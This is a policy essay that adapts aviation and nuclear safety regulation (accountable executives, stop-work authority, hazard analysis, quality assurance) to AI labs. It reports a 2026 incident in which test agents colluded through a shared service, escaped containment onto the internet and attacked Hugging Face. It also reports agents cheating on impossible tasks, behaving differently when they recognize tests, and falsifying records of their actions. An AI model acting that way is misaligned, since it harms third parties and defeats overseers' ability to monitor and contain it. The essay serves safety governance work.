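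Only a chief executive, or someone close to that level, is likely to meet all four conditions. The accountable executive must appoint managers to coordinate the safety management system, help find hazards, monitor risk controls and report back regularly. The executive can therefore delegate most of the work but remains responsible for it, and must also review the airline's safety performance and order changes when it is poor. The executive also signs the safety policy, so its promise of resources comes from the person who controls the budget.

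Section 5.23 requires an airline to identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk, that is, decide to go ahead although some danger remains. The regulation lets the airline choose the levels. It might let a department head accept a risk of minor damage but reserve any risk of death for the accountable executive. Without such a rule, a supervisor could accept a serious risk to keep a flight on time, and nobody would know afterwards whether he had the authority.

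An AI lab could meet these requirements within weeks. The conditions on money and staff matter most, because a lab could otherwise name a head of safety who controls neither. Anthropic's proposal that each developer name an officer accountable for its safety framework would be stronger with the same conditions. A regulator might also require the accountable executive to control computing power, since a lab's managers compete for chips as well as money. If the lab is part of a larger company, as Google DeepMind is, that executive might have to be someone at the parent company who decides how much computing power the lab gets.

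A lab could also keep a signed record of each decision to accept a risk, which an outsider could check against the list of people allowed to make such decisions. For example, a team leader might be allowed to accept the risk of a failed experiment, while only the accountable executive could let a new model edit the company's training code.

### Five posts that an airline must fill

Under the FAA's *Part 119—Certification*, a Part 121 airline needs qualified people working full-time in five posts or their equivalents. The FAA can approve fewer or different posts if the airline shows it can still operate with the highest degree of safety. The right-hand column below suggests the nearest post at a lab.

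| Airline post | Main experience required of an airline with large aircraft | Nearest post at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Director of Safety | No set certificate or number of years | Head of safety and risk |
| Director of Operations | Airline transport pilot certificate; three years managing operations in the last six; three years as pilot in command | Head of deployment, including internal use |
| Chief Pilot, for each category of aircraft | Airline transport pilot certificate; three years as pilot in command | Manager of the engineers who run training |
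| Director of Maintenance | Mechanic certificate; three years of maintenance or repair work in the last six; one year as a supervisor | Head of infrastructure and security |
| Chief Inspector | Mechanic certificate held for three years; three years of maintenance work, including one as an inspector | Head of model testing |

Everyone in these posts must know the airline's operations specifications, its manual and the relevant regulations. The manual must name each person and state their duties and authority. Oddly, the Director of Safety is the only one of the five without a specific experience requirement, although the general duty to be qualified still applies. Commuter and charter operators under Part 135 need only three of the posts, which do not include the Director of Safety.

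An airline must tell the FAA within 10 days if someone new takes one of the five posts or a post falls vacant. The regulation does not give a reason, but presumably it is that the FAA examined the managers' résumés before granting the certificate, so a new manager changes part of what it approved. A sudden resignation, or a safety post that stays empty for months, can also be an early sign of trouble.

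The notice rule would transfer to a lab almost unchanged. It would take little effort to follow, and a regulator could check it by asking staff whom they report to. The experience requirements would be much harder to copy because no government certifies people who test AI models, and few people have spent three years supervising the training of the most advanced ones. The FAA can make exceptions for managers with comparable experience, and an AI regulator would have to do this for nearly every manager at first.

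### Independent quality staff and the power to stop work

Criterion I of Appendix B, *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, holds the licensee responsible for its quality assurance (QA) program even if it delegates the program to contractors or consultants. The licensee must set out in writing the authority and duties of everyone whose work affects safety. QA staff need enough authority and freedom to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that their colleagues have carried them out. They must report to managers senior enough to give them independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. The people responsible for QA at a site must also have direct access to the managers they need to reach.

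Criterion I does not prescribe an organization chart, because companies and sites differ, but the NRC can still enforce it. In one case in the 1980s, it proposed a $40,000 fine for a violation.

Criterion I does not mention stop-work authority, which many people associate with independent QA. This authority lets quality staff halt a job without the consent of the manager responsible for the schedule. For example, an inspector who doubts the quality of some concrete could order the crew to stop pouring it. The closest requirement is in Criterion X, which covers hold points, the stages that work cannot pass until the licensee's representative has inspected or witnessed it and agreed that it may continue. Work stops automatically at a hold point, so it does not depend, as stop-work authority does, on someone noticing a problem and being willing to challenge a colleague.

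At a lab, stop-work authority would let a safety engineer pause a training run or cut off an agent's access to its tools. Engineers save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume a paused run and lose little except time. But if a lab paid $2 an hour for each of 100,000 chips, an idle day would cost $4.8 million. A safety engineer whose bonus depended on the release date would hesitate to incur that cost on a suspicion.

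Staff on duty at night also need this authority. Part 5 requires an airline to have an emergency response plan that delegates emergency authority throughout the company, and the accountable executive must approve it. A similar plan at a lab would let the night staff stop a group of agents without first reaching the chief executive.

It is easy to check whether a lab has a written stop-work policy, but much harder to check whether staff feel free to use it. A year without a stop could mean nothing went wrong or nobody dared to object. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that outside auditors use governance records and staff interviews to examine how a lab makes safety decisions. Interviews seem essential here because the records would not show stops that staff considered but decided against.

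### Why some nuclear plants went wrong

In the early 1980s Congress ordered the NRC to find out why several nuclear construction projects had gone badly wrong even though Appendix B had been in force for a decade. *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (Altman, Ankrum and Brach, 1984; NUREG-1055) reported the results.

The researchers visited and studied six projects between November 1982 and August 1983. Marble Hill in Indiana, South Texas, and Diablo Canyon in California had suffered major quality problems, while Palo Verde in Arizona, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, and Vogtle in Georgia apparently had not. The researchers also used a consultant's review of the Zimmer plant in Ohio and a partial review of the Midland project in Michigan. They spent more time on managers' attitudes, staffing, and how information moved through each company than on manuals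 and records.

Altman and colleagues concluded that the root cause was poor management. The failing companies had not kept control of their projects as a whole, and the breakdowns in quality assurance were often part of wider trouble with planning, purchasing and supervising contractors. Poor craftsmanship contributed, but Altman and colleagues treated it as a result of bad management, since even a good welder cannot make up for missing materials or constant design changes.

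Inexperience made things worse. Of the four projects with major problems that the study examined in full, three were the owner's first nuclear plant. These companies had built coal, oil or gas plants successfully and expected the same methods to work again. One chief executive called his company's planned reactor "just another tea kettle". Midland, however, ran into trouble even with an experienced owner and contractor.

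The study also describes how managers weakened their own quality staff. At one company, someone had warned senior managers that the QA manager might try to build an "empire", so they repeatedly refused his requests for more inspectors, which later proved justified. Elsewhere, three or four layers of management separated the site's QA manager from the executive in charge, and bad news sounded much less serious by the time it reached the top. Some executives heard the news but apparently did not believe it.

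The NRC shared the blame because it had granted construction permits without seriously examining whether the applicants could manage a nuclear project, and its inspectors had concentrated on paperwork.

Altman and colleagues found no QA structure that separated the good projects from the bad ones, which complicates the case for copying Criterion I. Quality staff reported at various levels, and only some had stop-work authority. The successful projects all had experience, active management, commitment to quality, and procedures that people followed.

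This finding doesn't prove that independence is useless, because every project in the study already had to meet Appendix B, which left no companies without a duty to have independent quality staff for comparison. The sample was also small, and the study did not measure how the problems affected safety. Still, the finding suggests that a regulator will learn very little about how well a lab is run by checking its organization chart.

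### Zimmer

The Cincinnati Gas and Electric Company began building Zimmer, its first nuclear plant, with a main contractor that had never built a commercial one. In early 1981 the NRC investigated allegations from present and former workers and from the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. On April 8 the NRC sent the company a letter recording the corrections the company had to make.

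The NRC (1982) later described a widespread breakdown in management, with violations of 12 of the 18 criteria in Appendix B. On November 24, 1981, it proposed a $200,000 fine for the lack of an acceptable QA program, false QA documents, and the intimidation and harassment of quality control inspectors. The company paid the fine.

The fine was tiny compared with the cost of the plant, and it did not solve the problem. On November 12, 1982, the NRC suspended safety-related construction (Lewis, 1982, *November 17, 1982 Meeting of Region III with Cincinnati Gas & Electric*). It also made the company hire an outside consultant to review its management. The consultant, Torrey Pines Technology, interviewed about 100 people and examined more than 3,200 documents.

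Torrey Pines found that managers had told employees and contractors to minimize the time and money they spent on QA. The QA staff was small and inexperienced. For most of the project, the manager responsible for Zimmer did not work at the site. Until 1981 the company's president seemed to lack an accurate picture of the QA program's failings, because the reports he received described individual emergencies and not the overall state of the work. In 1972 the company had written down who was responsible for what. Torrey Pines thought the document was adequate, but people on the project did not follow it properly.

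Zimmer never operated as a nuclear plant, and its owners later converted it to burn coal. According to Time's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant*, two of the three owners asked a court who would be liable for $1.6 billion if the project collapsed. By May 1984 the company had stopped nuclear work at Zimmer, laid off plant staff and moved to withdraw its license application, according to an NRC letter (1984).

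The Zimmer nuclear project had a formal QA program and a written division of responsibility, just as an AI lab may have a safety framework and a named safety officer. NRC inspectors had seen faults there for years, but the agency took strong action only after workers complained.

### Who can stop a lab

At the main labs, senior executives usually make the final decision about a risky model. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides what to do and whether to accept the remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, that committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

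Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, the chief executive shared the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who also had to tell the board about serious breaches. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left approval of response plans to internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council. Of the three documents, only Anthropic's gave a single named safety official a share of the final decision. All three dealt mainly with whether a model had adequate safeguards, not with who can halt a training run when something goes wrong.

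A board's formal powers may also be hard to use. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive in November 2023. Most employees threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

### Officers and boards in AI rules

The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on responsibility. A company that signs it must make particular executives responsible for managing systemic risks and have a board committee oversee them. Another executive, who cannot also run research or product development, must support and monitor the risk work. The company must also provide internal or external assurance that its risk management works, and must give the people responsible enough money, staff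 and computing power. The separation between monitoring and product development is close to the independence that Criterion I requires.

The White House accord relies on an independent board committee to review each company's compliance. Jayapal's charter framework would go furthest. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would give every company an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. Executives would sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter, under penalty of perjury. The board would also include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

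| Rule or proposal | Who answers for safety | Protection against commercial pressure | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts 5 and 119 | Executive who controls money and staff | Full-time Director of Safety; safety reports to the executive | FAA can suspend the certificate |
| Appendix B, Criterion I | The licensee, even if contractors do the work | QA staff independent of cost and schedule | NRC can fine the company or stop work |
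| EU Code of Practice | Named executives and a board committee | Executive who monitors risk cannot run research or products | Company loses this way of showing compliance with the AI Act |
| White House accord | Independent board committee | Committee's independence; outside auditor | No legal penalty |
| Jayapal's framework | Executives who sign certifications | Safety officer reports to the board | Possible prosecution for perjury |

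Jayapal's safety officer and aviation's accountable executive would do different jobs, and a lab needs both. A safety officer who reports to the board can warn the board without going through the chief executive, but does not control the company's money. The chief executive does, but is under the most pressure to release a product. If a lab had only an independent safety officer, the chief executive could treat safety as someone else's responsibility. Altman and colleagues saw this at some nuclear projects, where executives left quality to the QA department and paid little attention to it themselves.

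### Whether naming an officer changes anything

Critics of these rules can point to Zimmer. If commercial pressure comes from top management, an officer appointed by top management will feel it too, even if the law requires the company to name that officer. Altman and colleagues wrote that QA managers can be only as effective as top management permits. An AI lab racing its competitors is probably under more pressure than an electric utility with a local monopoly.

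Supporters reply that personal liability gives top executives a reason to behave differently. Cincinnati Gas and Electric was fined $200,000, but its president was not, whereas an executive who made a false certification under Jayapal's framework could go to prison. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act has similarly required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports since 2002, with criminal penalties for those who knowingly certify a false one. But the threat has limits. The first chief executive to stand trial under that provision, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 after several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

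A perjury charge would raise the same difficulty at a lab, because prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew the statement was false. Executives could then benefit from not asking questions. The president at Zimmer might have signed a quarterly certification in good faith, because nobody had given him accurate information. It is also harder to judge whether a lab's safety measures are adequate than whether its revenue figures are correct, so lawyers would probably draft certifications that commit executives to very little.

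Liability would therefore work better if the executive also had a duty to find out about safety problems. A license could require the safety officer to write an assessment before each certification and send the same text to the accountable executive and the board. An executive who signed after reading a warning could not easily claim ignorance. A chief executive who sets the safety officer's pay can discourage frank assessments, so the officer would also need protection. The simplest would be to let only the board set that pay or dismiss the officer, with notice to the regulator within 10 days, as airlines already give the FAA.

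## Assessing hazards before anything changes

Part 5 requires an airline to carry out safety risk management before it starts or changes an operation, so that risks are found before an executive has to decide whether to accept them. The four short sections that describe this process, §§ 5.51 to 5.57, contain very little that is specific to aviation. An AI lab could follow the same steps before giving a model new tools or network access, although it would struggle to quantify the risks.

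### The steps in Part 5

Under § 5.51 of the Code of Federal Regulations, four events start the process:

- the airline introduces a new system;
- it revises an existing system;
- it develops an operating procedure;
- it discovers, while monitoring its operations, a new hazard or a control that does not work.

The airline then analyzes the system. Section 5.53 requires it to consider the system's purpose, operating environment and procedures, the people, equipment and facilities the system needs, and its interfaces with other systems. Staff use this analysis to identify hazards.

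Section 5.55 requires the airline to analyze the risk from each hazard, decide whether that risk is acceptable, and evaluate any proposed control before introducing it. If the airline finds a hazard in its operating environment, § 5.57 requires it to notify anyone who contributes to the safety of its services and could help address the hazard, such as an airport or a maintenance contractor.

### A new braking procedure

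In December 2005 a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 landed in a snowstorm at Chicago Midway, ran off the end of the runway and hit a car, killing a six-year-old boy. The NTSB found that the pilots had been slow to use reverse thrust because they were distracted by the automatic brakes, which they were using for the first time. It criticized the airline's plan to introduce the new braking procedure without a period for crews to get used to it. Part 5, which did not yet exist, now requires airlines to assess the hazards of a new operating procedure before adopting it.

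Suppose an airline with the same plan makes 10,000 landings a year on short, snowy runways. Its safety staff judge that unfamiliar brakes would cause one overrun in every 20,000 of these landings, or one every two years, and that an overrun could kill someone. They might look up the result in a risk matrix, a table that combines severity with likelihood. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, publishes an example that airlines can adapt. This is a simpler one, with invented thresholds:

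| Expected frequency across the airline | Minor damage | Serious injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than once a year | Senior approval | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Once in 1 to 10 years | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Acceptable | Senior approval | Unacceptable |
| Less than once in 100 years | Acceptable | Acceptable | Senior approval |

A fatal overrun every two years is unacceptable, so the airline has to add controls. It could train crews in a simulator, let them practice on long, dry runways first, and require a 15% margin on the calculated landing distance. If the staff then estimate one overrun in 2 million landings, or one in 200 years, the change moves to the bottom row and a senior manager may approve it.

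The result depends on the staff's belief that their controls cut the risk a hundredfold. If the controls cut it only tenfold, the airline should expect an overrun every 20 years and should not go ahead. An airline can at least test this belief, because flight recorders show how much runway each landing used. Near-overruns are far more common than overruns, so the airline should see a problem developing before anyone dies.

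Part 5 doesn't mention a risk matrix or set a numerical limit on risk, so an airline chooses its own thresholds. Aircraft designers do have a numerical standard, because FAA guidance expects a system failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. An AI lab would have no such design standard, so if it chose its own thresholds, it could follow every step of the process and still accept a very large risk. A regulator would need to approve the lab's thresholds as well as its process.

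### Which changes a nuclear licensee may make alone

Under Part 5, the airline decides whether even a major change is safe, although other rules may require approval. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a nuclear plant's licensee may make some changes alone but needs the NRC's approval before making others. Each plant has a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its designers analyzed. The rule covers changes to the plant or procedures described in that report, and tests or experiments the report does not describe.

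A change to the technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the license, always needs approval. The licensee must also get approval for any other change that would:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an analyzed accident, or in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction;
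- create the possibility of a different type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result, from any already analyzed;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation that the report uses.

Under § 50.59, the licensee itself judges whether a change needs the NRC's prior approval. It must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years. This saves both sides much work, but the NRC may learn of a bad judgment too late. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011, and concluded that most of the redesign did not need prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year of use, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many other tubes. Edison closed the plant permanently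 in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency's inspectors had missed weaknesses in the utility's evaluation.

An AI lab has no equivalent of the safety analysis report, so it has no agreed description to judge changes against. It would have to write one, covering what its agents can reach, which controls contain them and which accidents it has considered. Some of the nuclear criteria would then carry over easily. Fixing a fault in a test program would usually not need approval, but connecting agents to a new network would, because it might create a different type of accident from those in the report.

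### What OpenAI would have had to analyze

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The clearest example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI published a technical report in August, together with a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the attack.

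The table below applies the five headings of § 5.53 to the test as OpenAI has described it. The right-hand column lists the hazards that an analysis under those headings should have identified.

| What the analysis must consider | OpenAI's test | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Function and purpose | Measure the models' greatest hacking ability, with the usual safeguards switched off | Capable agents with little to discourage them from real attacks |
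| Operating environment | Isolated computers inside OpenAI's research network | An agent that gets past one control may reach real systems |
| Processes and procedures | Very long attempts at 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved | Agents stuck on impossible tasks look for other ways to succeed |
| People, equipment and facilities | On-call staff, but no automatic monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Nobody notices in time, or nobody feels able to stop the run |
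| Interfaces | A service supplying software packages, shared by the agents and connected to the internet | Agents use it to communicate with each other and reach the outside world |

OpenAI could have foreseen these hazards without a new theory of AI. It could have counted the unsolved tasks from its own results, and its engineers knew that the agents shared the package service. METR, an outside research group that OpenAI invited to investigate, understands that nobody had designed the service to keep its users apart (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, which ExploitGym included by accident.

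### The decision to restart

OpenAI had several chances to do such an analysis. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and others gaining internet access that the company had not allowed. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were exchanging messages through the shared service, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

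On July 4 the agents overloaded the service and it failed. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and told the software's developer about one of them. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

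Under Part 5, the late-May sighting, the June alarm and the July compromise would each have started the process again, because each revealed a control that did not work. Before the restart, OpenAI would have had to judge whether the risk was acceptable with its repairs in place. The research model was also a hazard, because repairing one service would not remove a tendency to look for other weaknesses. The model had trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and unauthorized internet access, and OpenAI later found that attempts to probe restricted systems had become more common over one of its training runs.

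A formal process might still have reached the wrong answer, because the staff who let the June run continue had looked at the evidence, and a form with five headings would not necessarily have changed their minds. But a rule on who may accept a risk would probably have sent the question to someone more senior. The leaders handling the July compromise did not realize how significant the message board was, according to OpenAI, although another team had seen it six weeks earlier. A written record of known hazards, which any restart had to address, might have alerted them to its significance.

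A rule like § 50.59 would have been stricter, requiring OpenAI to get outside approval to resume on July 7. Agents had taken control of a system meant to contain them, so the lab's original description of the test was wrong and a different type of accident was plainly possible.

The notice duty in § 5.57 would have done less for the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI's July 6 warning to the software developer is the sort of notice the rule requires. But Hugging Face did not supply the test, so it might not have counted as a contributor to the test's safety, even though agents in other OpenAI runs had already acted without permission on its site in May. A version for AI labs should also require notice to outsiders whom a hazard could harm.

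OpenAI's two documents differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the shorter account says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, saying the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

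Outsiders have confirmed only part of this history. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Their remit covered the agents' behavior but not OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The account of which staff knew what, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI alone, as does the claim that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim probably overstates how well a monitor would have done in July, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from the incident.

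### Why likelihood is so hard to estimate

A lab that followed Part 5 would complete the system analysis without much trouble and then have to estimate likelihood. Suppose it runs 1,000 independent tests of an agent and sees no dangerous behavior. If the chance of such behavior in each test is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^1,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The lab can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3%.

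If the lab then runs 30,000 agents at once, a rate just under that limit would produce about 90 incidents (30,000 × 0.003). The true rate might be far lower, but 1,000 clean tests are too few to show it. Lowering the limit to one incident among 30,000 agents would take about 90,000 clean tests. If each agent did one task a day, lowering it to one incident a year would take about 33 million.

Even these numbers depend on the tests resembling real use. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved, which make up only 22% of ExploitGym. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A thousand clean runs on easier tasks, with less time to reason, would have been falsely reassuring. On July 20, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in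 an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It describes a different model, built for long tasks, that failed during limited internal use in ways OpenAI's evaluations had not captured.

The calculation also assumes that agents act independently, but the agents at OpenAI did not. METR reports that one agent set up the main message board and more than 50 others joined within hours. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. If one agent can recruit hundreds, a rare failure can become a very large incident, and tests of agents working alone would not reveal this.

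### Models that recognize tests

The bound is weaker still if the model can recognize when it is being tested. If it behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of them, only 100 of the lab's 1,000 clean results are evidence about real use. The limit rises to about 3%, which would allow nearly 900 incidents among 30,000 agents. If the model recognizes every test, the results provide no limit.

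The lab can't simply correct for this, because it does not know what share of the tests the model recognized. It can look for signs in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Running more tests may not help, because whether a test measures what it claims to is a separate problem of test design.

Pilots may also fly more carefully when an inspector is in the cockpit. An airline can compare those flights with thousands of others because recorders run on every flight. A lab could compare tests with ordinary use in the same way if it keeps reliable records of both. METR found that in about 7% of the agent records it assessed, the agent had successfully falsified part of the record of its actions. All the cases were minor, but they are a reason to store records where agents can't change them.

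### Arguments in place of frequencies

Some safety engineers reply that a lab can justify a decision by making a safety case, even if it doesn't know how often a model misbehaves. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases are an old idea in other dangerous industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI labs should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

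A safety case for a test with new tools could assume that the agents will try to escape and argue that they would fail because, for example, the computers have no physical connection to the internet and staff can cut the power. This argument does not depend on the agents' intentions, which nobody can directly inspect. The lab can support it with network diagrams, inspections and deliberate attempts to break out, and an outside inspector can repeat many of those checks.

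OpenAI adopted the idea after the Hugging Face attack. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, it argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because unexpected behavior can appear at each new level of capability, which makes it hard to construct an argument as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

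According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for checks on training data for flawed tasks, attacks on the lab's own containment using models from the same training run, live monitoring and tamper-proof records. Labs should also set thresholds that would block a run and track whether models recognize tests. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that the guidelines call for several senior managers to review each safety case, with any one of them able to veto the run. These might include the head of research, head of safety and chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

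These rules would have addressed much of what went wrong in July, but they cover reinforcement learning and not the internal or external deployment of a model. OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that it now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release, and that frontier training should have no live internet access. All of this remains OpenAI's own policy, which it can change.

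Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers writing a safety case still have to assess how likely and how severe each risk is. They must also draw a boundary around the system, and if they draw it too narrowly, they will overlook some risks. In OpenAI's test, for example, a safety case that covered the agents' isolated computers but left out the shared package service might have looked convincing on July 7.

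The same mistake can make the calculated risk too low. If a lab has three barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three should fail together only once in a million attempts. If the barriers all rely on one service, an agent that takes over that service could defeat all three, and the true figure might be closer to one in 100. An inspector should therefore check what the barriers have in common before assessing how strong each one is.

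Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects companies under pressure to keep writing unconvincing safety cases and getting them approved, which would make dangerous work look respectable. He also objects that blocking unsafe deployments does nothing about other hazards, such as the theft of a lab's research.

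His objection is strongest when the safety case depends on the model's good behavior and weaker when it depends on containment, because a regulator can check that a network is disconnected without understanding the model. A lab that could not justify connecting its agents to a live network could usually run the test on a closed one, though the test would be less convenient and less realistic. Internal deployment can't be isolated in the same way, since employees use a model to work on the company's real code and systems. For that work a lab must either limit what the model can reach or rely on evidence about its behavior, and that evidence is still weak.

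## Control of designs, tests and records

A safety case or a proving period depends on ordinary evidence, such as which version of a system staff tested and whether the test could have revealed a problem. Ten of the 18 criteria in Appendix B govern how a nuclear licensee produces that evidence. The criteria are brief, so the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a more detailed standard, NQA-1. *Quality Assurance Program Requirements for Nuclear Facilities* (1986), an early edition, is organized by the 18 criteria, as are later editions.

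An AI lab could apply the same criteria to a checkpoint, a saved version of a model in training. Suppose a lab wants its engineers to use checkpoint 40 on the company's own code. Its safety framework requires tighter security for any model that can break into computer networks, so staff first give the checkpoint 200 hacking tasks. The tighter security will apply if the checkpoint solves at least half.

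### Designs, procedures and documents

Criterion III of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50* requires the licensee to translate the design correctly into specifications and procedures. Someone other than the designer must check the design, although that person may work for the same company. If the check is a test of a prototype, it must take place under "the most adverse design conditions".

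Altman and colleagues counted the earlier units at Vogtle, a nuclear plant in Georgia, among the better-run projects. While Southern Nuclear was building Unit 3 there, it tested backup batteries without using the heaviest load they might face in an accident, according to the NRC's *Vogtle Unit 3 4Q/2021 Performance Summary*. The NRC rated the fault as having very low safety significance, and the company changed the test.

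The lab could make the same mistake when it turns a sentence in its framework into 200 tasks. If staff give checkpoint 40 ten minutes per task, but a real attacker could run it for a week, a low score means little. A colleague who did not write the tasks should look for such gaps.

The design of an AI model is much harder to check than that of aircraft software. Aircraft software makers follow a standard called DO-178C, which *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes. For the most critical software, every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement forward to a test. Code that no requirement calls for counts as a fault even if it works. Nobody can trace model weights this way, because training produces them from data and no engineer decides what each one is for.

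Zietsman suggests instead controlling the written instructions that govern a model, such as its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's request). He is promoting his own method for scoring such documents, and clear instructions don't guarantee that a model will follow them. But with these controls, the lab could at least show which instructions checkpoint 40 had during its test.

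Criterion V requires staff to follow written instructions that include a standard for judging whether the work was done properly. At Vogtle, one standard was a one-inch gap between safety cables and other cables, but workers did not always keep it. When the NRC increased its oversight of the site, it explained that the conduits and cable trays are meant to stop a single event from disabling redundant safety equipment (NRC, 2021). In May 2021, staff also tested the reactor's cooling system without finishing each step before starting the next, and the pressure rose above the relief valves' settings.

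For checkpoint 40, the instructions would list the tools, the time per task, the number of attempts and the grading method. They would also have to state the pass mark before anyone saw a score. If the checkpoint solved 101 of 200 tasks, a manager could bring the result under half by discarding three of the solved tasks as unfair, since 98 of 197 is 49.7%.

Some tasks are unfair, so the lab needs a proper way to remove them. Criterion VI, on document control, requires the group that approved a document to approve changes to it, unless the licensee names another group. It also requires the current version to be available where people do the work. In 1981 Pacific Gas and Electric discovered that engineers had used a diagram of the wrong reactor to design earthquake supports at Diablo Canyon, whose two reactors are mirror images of each other. The NRC suspended the first reactor's license that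 November.

An AI lab has an advantage here because its programmers already use version control, which records who changed each line and can reject unreviewed changes. The lab would have to put its hacking tasks, grading rules and prompts under the same control. The people who approve a change to the tasks should not know how it will affect the score.

### Identity, status and inspection

Criterion VIII requires the licensee to keep every part identifiable from manufacture to use. A steel pipe might carry its batch number, so that if the mill later finds the batch was brittle, the plant can locate every pipe from it. When workers cut up a marked item, ASME requires them to transfer the marking to each piece.

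A lab can identify a checkpoint more reliably than a mill can identify a pipe, because standard software computes a short fingerprint from the file that changes if even one weight changes. However, the model that engineers use often differs from the one that staff tested. The lab may have trained it further, compressed it to run more cheaply or connected it to new tools. ASME requires a plant to inspect or test an item again after modifying it. Under the same rule, every model derived from checkpoint 40 would have its own fingerprint, a link to the version it was made from and a written decision on which tests to repeat.

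Criterion XIV requires the licensee to mark which items have passed their checks and which equipment is in service. Two days before the accident of March 1979, staff at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania closed two valves in the emergency water supply for a test and left them closed. Once the accident began, operators took about eight minutes to notice. A maintenance tag, itself a status marker, covered one of the lights that showed a valve's position.

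The lab could label checkpoint 40 as untested, approved for certain uses or withdrawn. Unlike a paper tag, the label could be enforced by software that blocks untested checkpoints from loading. An outside inspector could check this in minutes by trying to load one.

Criterion X prohibits people from inspecting their own work. Before a crew pours a concrete wall, for example, an inspector who did not place the reinforcing bars compares them with the drawing, because the concrete will cover them. ASME also prohibits inspectors from reporting directly to the supervisor of the work, and requires the company to reassess their competence at least every three years.

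An inspector at the lab could read a random sample of checkpoint 40's attempts to check the automatic grades. If the grading software marked 5% of attempts wrongly, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.95^60). Checking the sample would take an afternoon or two, and the inspector would need to know enough about hacking to recognize a wrong grade.

### Is training a special process?

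Criterion IX covers special processes, such as welding, heat treatment and nondestructive testing. ASME defines a special process as one where the result depends heavily on process control or the workers' skill, and where inspectors can't readily judge the quality from the finished product.

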